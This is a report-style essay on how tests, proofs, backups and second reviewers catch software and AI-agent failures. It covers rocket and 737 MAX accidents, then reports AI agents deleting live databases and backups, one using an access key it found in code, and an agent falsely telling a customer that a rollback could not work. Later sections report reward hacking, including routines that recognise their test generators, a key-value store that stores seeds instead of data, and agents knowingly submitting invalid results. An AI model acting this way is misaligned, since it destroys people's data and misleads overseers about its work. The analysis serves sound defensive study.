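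A realistic test has an advantage here because the people running it don't have to know about the false signal. If they unfold real legs with real sensors attached and run the software through to landing, the hardware produces the signal. Prokop recommends this kind of test for this reason.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded in 1996, is a better case for proof. Software reused from Ariane 4 tried to convert a number that was too large for the space available. The main guidance computer and its backup, which ran the same software and received the same value, both shut down, as their designers intended. According to the accident report that Leveson quotes, the Ariane engineers were used to random hardware faults, where switching to a backup makes sense.

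An attempt to prove that the conversion works for every input would have failed. Engineers could have completed the proof by assuming that the value stays small, which was reasonable on Ariane 4. But they would have written that assumption down, and anyone reusing the software on a faster rocket would have had a specific condition to check. A simulation of Ariane 5's flight path could have exposed the same fault.

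Leveson also blames management. In 1999, a Titan rocket put a military satellite into a useless orbit. While the rocket was still on the launch pad, its software showed no rotation, although it should have detected the Earth's. Engineers noticed problems and reported them, but nobody was responsible for following up. More tests or proofs don't help much when people ignore the results. An automatic check that blocked the launch might have helped, provided nobody had permission to switch it off casually.

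Her five accidents show that correct components are not enough for safety, but not that they are unimportant or that nobody can prove anything about a whole system. Proving a property of a whole system is much more work than proving a property of its software alone, because the model must also include the hardware and its operators.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a flight-control program called MCAS, which lowered the nose when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots eventually lost control.

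The sensors failed, but the software did what Boeing had designed it to do. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract the problem. The danger came from combining a single sensor, a program that could act repeatedly, and crews who had to work out what was happening while several warnings went off at once.

The result of a proof would have depended on the rule. Consider two possible specifications:

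- *When the sensor reading is too high, MCAS lowers the nose.* The program met this specification, so a correct proof would have approved the dangerous design.
- *No single faulty sensor can make MCAS push the nose down further than the pilots can correct.* The original program didn't meet this one. A prover would have looked for a limit on the total effect of repeated commands and found none that was low enough.

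Engineers could have written the second rule beforehand, since aircraft designers routinely ask what happens when one part fails. Prokop's team still put the 737 MAX among nine incidents that it thought nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Prokop describes this category as highly subjective, and it is hard to accept that nobody could have foreseen a faulty sensor. Boeing mainly misjudged how serious the failure would be for a real crew.

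That misjudgement could have undermined a proof of the second rule too. A model of what pilots can correct has to include their strength and reaction time. If engineers had used Boeing's assumption that pilots respond within seconds, the proof might have succeeded. Simulator tests with ordinary airline crews, a faulty sensor and all the resulting alarms would have checked that assumption.

A second program written from the same requirements would probably have used the same sensor and made the same mistake. Comparing the two sensors would have worked much better. Boeing's revised software does this, and it acts only once each time the angle becomes too high. A staged rollout is a poor defence when the first failure can kill everyone on board, but grounding the fleet after the first crash, which killed 189 people, would have saved the 157 who died in the second.

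### Four deletions by AI agents

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Some of the best-known cases are deletions. The details come mostly from users and news reports rather than from technical investigations like the one CrowdStrike published, so the causes are less certain.

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database and then told the customer that a rollback couldn't restore the data. The customer tried one and it worked. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

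In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped the database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds, as reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to reach the live database, and deleted the backups as well.

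In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system and destroyed a developer's database, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Backups restored only part of the data.

**A television season, October 2026.** An AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition's entire upcoming season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server and erased months of work a few weeks before release, according to Tom's Hardware (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). The show couldn't air, so the producers evidently had no usable copy of the finished edit.

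TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers a case in which Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. People can't react fast enough to stop such a deletion halfway. A developer who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,000 files.

The table gives a judgement of what each method could have done, based on these accounts.

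| Case | Tests beforehand | A second agent | Staged rollout or undo | Proof gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, if a trial on a copy included the same kind of task | Perhaps, if it had to approve the command | Undo worked | Yes, if the gate knew which database was live |
| PocketOS | Only if the trial also left a powerful key in the code | Only if the key couldn't bypass its approval | Yes, with backups the agent couldn't delete | Only if the key couldn't bypass the gate |
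| Developer's database | Yes, if the trial used the same misleading setup | Doubtful, because it might make the same mistake | Undo worked in part | Yes, if the gate identified the live system for itself |
| Television season | Perhaps, with a realistic copy of the server | Probably, if it had to approve each deletion | Yes, with a separate copy | Yes, if the gate knew which files had no copy |

In these cases, releasing a new agent in stages would have helped less than being able to undo its actions, because one agent working on one system was enough to cause the whole loss. Each victim's loss depended mainly on whether a copy survived where the agent couldn't damage it.

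### The rule a proof would have needed

Almost the same specification would have covered all four deletions. Let A be everything that the agent has permission to delete. The rule is:

for every live record r that a command deletes, a complete copy of r exists outside A.

This rule is ordinary advice about backups, so anyone who has managed a database could have written it before the accidents. The deletions differ in this way from the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, where the people writing the software's requirements left out a fact about the hardware.

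The difficulty is again in the gate's model, which must specify which systems are live, where the copies are and what every key allows. The gate couldn't have relied on Claude Opus 5 for this information, so engineers would have to make the gate identify the system independently, for instance from its network address.

The gate must also control every route to the data. By Smith's account, the PocketOS agent found its own key, so it could have reached the database without submitting any proof. Removing the key from the code, or issuing one that can't delete databases, would have prevented the loss without a proof gate. Antipov draws a similar lesson about the danger of giving an agent unlimited permissions. A proof could still show that a complicated set of permissions leaves no way to delete the last copy of the data, which is hard for a person to check by reading them.

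### A second agent with new evidence

A simple vote among agents wouldn't have helped much in the offline reconstruction of the Replit accident, where AI models wiped the database about half the time. A second agent is more useful if it sees evidence the first one lacked when it proposed the change.

PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) tests such an arrangement on Postgres, a widely used database system. Leading AI models acting alone broke live databases 13 times. The company then divided the work into three roles. An AI agent called the Analyst investigates the problem, drafts a change and rehearses it on clones of the database. A second AI agent, the Auditor, reviews the draft and measurements from the clones, then approves the draft, rejects it or sends it back. Only the Actor, a conventional program, can change the live database.

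This arrangement blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 99.7 percent of the safe ones. With so few harmful cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share blocked runs from 64 percent to nearly 100, assuming the cases are independent. PostgresAI sells database-cloning software, so it has an interest in the result. Still, rehearsing a change on a clone should work better than a vote, because if the change deletes a table, the table disappears from the clone even when both agents misunderstood the command.

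If the same rates applied to the online retailer, it would have one harmful change every 130 days instead of one every ten days. The Auditor would hold back about 30 good changes a day out of 10,000, which an employee could review in half an hour. The retailer's rates would probably differ, because a refund to the wrong customer looks normal on a clone.

### Which accidents become public

News outlets are more likely to report a deleted television season than a refund sent to the wrong customer. Suppose that in one year AI agents wipe 100 databases and send a million refunds to the wrong people. If half of the deletions and one in 100,000 of the refunds become public, the public record will contain 50 deletions and 10 refunds. Deletions will make up 83 percent of the record but only about 0.01 percent of the errors.

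Deletions are unusually easy to describe in a rule, so the published cases probably make both proof gates and simple monitors look more useful against everyday mistakes than they are. The retailer's limit on deleting more than 50 records is one such monitor.

Accident records also understate how well tests and backups work. Nearly every company uses them in some form, so most accidents happen in spite of them, and accident reports leave out the faults that tests caught. Few AI agents have worked behind a proof gate, so a lack of accidents there would be weak evidence that proof gates prevent them. Even the random sample that Yuan and colleagues used may undercount configuration mistakes, because it came from bug reports and, as they note, users more often discuss those mistakes in forums.

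The retailer can get better evidence from its own records. At one harmful change every ten days, it will have about 36 in a year. For each one, staff could check whether the change broke a rule they could reasonably have written beforehand, and whether the gate would have had the right facts to apply it. If both were true for nine of the 36, the estimated share of harmful changes that the gate could have stopped would be 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 42 percent. That range is wide, but it would be based on the retailer's own accidents, including the wrong refunds that never reach the news.

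## Are an AI's mistakes random, or shaped by the checks it must pass?

The retailer can use its own accident records to predict next year's accidents only if staff can recognise the agent's mistakes. Similarly, Omohundro's concession about testing holds only if inputs that cause failures turn up by chance, about as often in use as in the tests. An attacker breaks this condition by searching for such inputs, and training can break it even when nobody is attacking.

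Suppose the retailer trains its agent by rewarding it for closing requests without a complaint. Customers complain when a refund is too small, but few do when it is too large. Training then removes the mistakes that cost customers money and leaves, or even encourages, those that cost the retailer money. After a few months complaints have almost stopped, and the 3/n bound gives a very low limit on the complaint rate but no limit on the rate of wrong refunds. This can happen without anyone planning it or the agent trying to deceive anyone.

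### Retrying until the tests pass

The same thing can happen when an agent keeps rewriting a program until it passes a set of tests. Suppose 5 percent of the programs it writes are wrong, and the tests catch 99 percent of the wrong ones and accept every correct one. Of 10,000 first attempts, 9,500 are correct and 500 are wrong. The tests reject 495 of those 500 and accept five, so about one accepted program in 1,900 is wrong.

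If w is the share of candidates that are wrong and m is the share of wrong candidates that the tests miss, the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

wm / (wm + 1 − w).

Blind retrying doesn't change this share if every task is equally hard, because each new attempt has the same chances of being right or wrong. But tasks usually differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent always solves 95 percent of its tasks and can never solve the other 5 percent. With one attempt per task, one accepted program in 1,900 is still wrong. With up to 100 attempts per task, the agent has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting a wrong program accepted on each unsolvable task, and about 3.2 percent of accepted programs are wrong. With unlimited retries, the share reaches 5 percent, the same as without tests.

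Retries can also raise m. If the agent sees which input failed and what answer the test expected, it can add a special case for that input without fixing the underlying mistake. The table shows how the share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on both quantities.

| Candidates that are wrong | Tests miss 1% of wrong ones | Tests miss 20% | Tests miss 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
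| 50% | 1.0% | 17% | 33% |
| 95% | 16% | 79% | 90% |

On hard problems, most candidate programs are wrong, so many wrong programs pass even good tests. If the agent has also learned to fit the tests, nearly every program that passes may be wrong.

Selection weakens the 3/n bound for the same reason. A program that fails on 1 percent of inputs passes 300 random tests only about 5 percent of the time. But if an agent writes 100 such programs that fail on different inputs, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one will pass.

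Statisticians can correct for this only if a rejected version reveals nothing except that it failed. A program with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability about e⁻ᵖⁿ, so the chance that any of N such programs passes is at most Ne⁻ᵖⁿ. Setting this bound to 5 percent gives an upper limit of ln(20N)/n on the failure rate. If the retailer tries 20 versions of the agent's instructions on the same 30,000 trials and keeps one that passes them all, the limit is about 6/n, or one in 5,000, which is modestly worse than the one in 10,000 for a single version. If someone studies the failed trials and patches the agent to pass them, the formula no longer holds, because an agent could pass by memorizing 30,000 answers.

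### Fast routines that recognized their tests

A programming competition in the summer of 2026 shows how far such fitting can go. GPU MODE, a community of graphics-chip programmers, invited people and their AI agents to submit fast routines for QR factorization, which splits a matrix into two simpler ones. The organizers checked each entry on 22 test cases, then checked and timed it on 12 more. The winning entry was 107 times as fast as the baseline, which used NVIDIA's own routine.

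Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, audited the five highest-ranked entries. They kept the organizers' input generator and accuracy checker, and the seven matrix sizes from the scored cases. They combined each size with ten kinds of matrix, five settings for sensitivity to rounding errors, and three random seeds, giving 1,050 test cases.

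All five entries had passed all 12 scored cases. In rank order, they failed 155, 46, 327, 3 and 357 of the new audit cases, while the baseline failed none. The fifth-ranked entry failed about a third of the audit cases, so it would have had less than a 1 percent chance of passing 12 drawn at random.

Four of the five entries contained code that recognized how the generator had built its matrices. One checked four matrices in a batch and, if they matched a certain construction, processed only 768 of the 1,024 columns. The most reliable entry, ranked fourth, used its own fast methods on some inputs and a standard routine on others. All three of its failures came from the fast methods.

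The winner's 155 failures don't mean that it would fail on 15 percent of real calculations, because the audit wasn't a sample of ordinary use. People may also have written some of the special cases, since a person can fit a routine to 12 cases too. But one participant whose entry was in the audit was new to the problem and reported nearly 2,000 experiments with coding agents in fifteen days, more than most people would have the patience to do by hand.

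Other rounds had similar results. Fountoulakis and colleagues audited the top five entries in each of four such competitions. All 20 had passed the scored cases in their own round, but 18 failed on additional inputs.

### A database that didn't store its data

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), Liu, Krentsel and colleagues had AI agents build key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The agents' goal was speed, and the main correctness rule was that reading a key must return the value last written to it.

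After about a dozen rounds without progress, one store suddenly became six times as fast. The gain surprised a human reviewer, who checked the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads data. The benchmark calculated its test values from each key and a small seed. The agent had noticed this, so its program kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on each read. Every answer was correct, but the store didn't contain the data. A real customer's address can't be recalculated from a seed, so the program would have been useless to the retailer.

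The agents found other shortcuts. One store put each record in the slot given by its key, skipping the usual step that spreads keys evenly. This worked because the keys in the test data were closely packed whole numbers, but with most real keys the store would have silently returned wrong results. When the researchers gave the same job to Claude Code without their planning and checking system, one of its programs postponed part of the work until the untimed validation phase.

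Reward hacking is when a system raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that it requires "neither deception nor an intent to evade evaluation". They think human programmers are less prone to it because they know many things that nobody writes down, for example that a database should store what people put in it.

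### How often models exploit a faulty test

To measure this tendency, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a test might require the answer 3 when the correct answer according to the description was 2. The models had instructions to follow the description and to stop if the tests were flawed, so any model that passed the tests had disobeyed its instructions.

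A programming task can't be passed honestly if one of the expected answers in its tests is wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of such tasks drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9 percent of short programming problems altered in the same way. In another version of the software tasks, two tests contradicted each other. Letting models resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised their average cheating rate on this version from 33 to 38 percent, and their success rate on the original tasks from 80 to 83 percent.

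These rates would be far too high as estimates for ordinary work, because the tasks had no honest solution that passed. Newer models may also behave differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could solve honestly but that also offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The models took the shortcuts between 0 and 13.9 percent of the time. Models that almost never took them on the standard tasks did so more often on harder variants, as we would expect from the formula when correct solutions are rare. *EvilGenie* (2025) likewise found much more reward hacking on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although it had only nine ambiguous problems.

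The problem persists in a newer test, *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Seven leading agents exploited the shortcuts in 57.1 percent of runs. They often submitted results that they had recognized as invalid, which makes those results hard to call accidents.

A system can also overfit to valid tests. In *AgentSWE* (2026), the model Qwen3.6 had to build an AI agent that analyses databases, and received scores on two development cases. Over ten rounds it raised its average score from 38 to 99. Its final program looked for phrases from those two cases and ran queries written for them, without ever calling the language model that was supposed to do the analysis.

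### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Most code that passes tests isn't a trick, but it may still be unfit for use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects whether they would accept AI-written changes. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes, according to the technology news site The Decoder. About half of the changes that had passed automated tests were not good enough to accept, even after METR (2026) adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

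That doesn't mean half of the programs gave wrong results, because some maintainers objected to poor code quality. Other changes broke unrelated code or didn't do their main job. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their work after a review. In an earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), changes that passed all the human-written tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average.

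Other studies measured functional errors more directly. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which a coding agent's work passed a test the agent had chosen. In about half of those runs, the agent had chosen the right test file, but 28 percent of the changes from that half still failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of a widely used benchmark in which 7.8 percent of the supposedly correct changes failed the developers' own tests.

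Human approval doesn't always catch such errors. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at 30 AI-written changes that were meant to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Nine gave no significant speedup or made the software slower. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. Most of the tests merged with the changes also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the changes had achieved anything.

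### Can an agent game a proof?

An agent can't prove a program correct for all inputs by memorizing some of them. The program with queries for two development cases would fail if it had to be correct for every request. The key-value store would fail too, because no 16-byte seed can reproduce every possible 100-byte value. A proved error bound for the QR routines would have to hold for every matrix that meets its assumptions, including the kinds missing from the 12 scored cases.

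Testing can miss a program that breaks the written requirements on an untested input. Krentsel and colleagues call this the evaluation gap, and a sound proof closes it. The proof doesn't close the gap between the requirements and what people want, or the gap between the model and the real world.

An optimizer can exploit either of the remaining gaps. Someone could prove the seed-storing database correct if the model allowed only values that the benchmark could generate. Krentsel and colleagues also describe an optimizer that had to balance work among the "experts", or specialised parts, of an AI model. It improved its score by sending some experts no work. A proof that the balance score was high would have been valid, because nobody had required every expert to receive work.

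The formula for retries also applies here, with m as the share of wrong programs that meet the specification. If the specification excludes every wrong program, m is zero, and the agent can retry forever without getting a wrong program accepted. If 1 percent of wrong programs meet it and 95 percent of candidates are wrong, then 16 percent of the accepted programs are wrong, as with tests. Vacuous proofs are an extreme case, because wrong programs then meet the specification trivially.

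Retrying also makes bugs in the proof checker more dangerous, because an agent that spends days trying to prove a false statement might find one.

With a good specification, proof can make aggressive optimization safer. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026), AI agents repeatedly rewrote the compression library lean-zip to make it faster. After each change, Lean rechecked the proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. On one 212 MB collection of files, the optimized library took 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a version written in Rust, though some other libraries were still faster. The agents couldn't gain speed by corrupting the data, which they might have done if the only check had been a few sample files. The proof doesn't cover how small the compressed files are, so somebody still has to measure that.

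Proofs for numerical routines are less advanced. Fountoulakis and colleagues are building a Lean library of error bounds, but its current bounds assume that no number becomes too large or too small for the computer to represent. The competition's winner returned infinite or undefined values on some matrices, and these bounds might not cover those cases.

### Hidden tests and fresh inputs

Hiding the tests from a model makes it harder for the model to fit a program to them. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks, since they could no longer learn from the tests what the program was supposed to do. Letting the models read the tests but not edit them restored their performance, though they could still write special cases for those tests. A developer can combine the two approaches by showing the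 model some tests during the work and hiding others until the final decision.

However, hidden tests have to match the written task. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) loosened a single requirement in tests that seemed stricter than the task description, and many rejected programs then passed, so a developer who relied on the original tests would have thrown away usable work.

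Fresh inputs help only if they differ in ways that affect whether the program fails. The QR competition could check up to 50 matrices for each scored case, but they were all of the same kind and size. The audit exposed the failures by combining kinds and sizes that the scored cases had left out. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend adding hidden randomness to the stored values, so that a program can't use the seed trick to recalculate them. They also recommend scrambling the keys and restarting the database to see whether the data survive.

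Simple precautions can be very effective. In Thaman's benchmark, changes to the test environment reduced exploitation by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent, without lowering the success rate. Letting models report a faulty task and stop can also help. When Zhong and colleagues did this, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Instructions alone are unreliable. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating on short problems from 92 to 1 percent, while reminders about validity in *BAITBENCH* lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

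### Separate authors and human review

An agent that writes both a program and its tests can make the same omission in both. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote 154 tests, none of which covered the application's core function. A separate tester would have had a better chance of noticing the gap, though this is only one developer's experience.

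Liu and colleagues used a separate AI auditor that periodically read the code, looked for shortcuts and added tests to block them. Their full system produced a store that passed all its tests for each of 18 specifications, while Claude Code working alone exploited the checks for some of those specifications. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the auditor, because the full system also had agents for planning and criticism.

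Before anyone tries to prove a formal statement in Lean, Fountoulakis and colleagues have agents that didn't write it compare it with the original mathematics. In more thorough reviews, one agent translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original, and another compares the two. After the review, the proving agent can't change the statement. The researchers acknowledge that separate reviewers can still make the same mistake. Krentsel and colleagues similarly point out that extra code reviewers who read the same incomplete requirements may all fail to notice what the requirements leave out.

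People who know what the system is for can supply requirements missing from the specification, though often only after seeing a result they don't like. In one of Liu and colleagues' early runs, the specification gave the database a memory budget of 8 GB. The agent's program used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of starting work. The researchers had assumed that any sensible program would leave some memory free. After they added this as a requirement, the same agent left about 15 percent free.

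People can't carefully check every result, so it makes sense for them to focus on surprising ones. A person caught the seed-storing database because a sixfold gain looked too good. Krentsel and colleagues suggest a similar rule for an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100, which should ask a person before it issues its first refund above $1,000.
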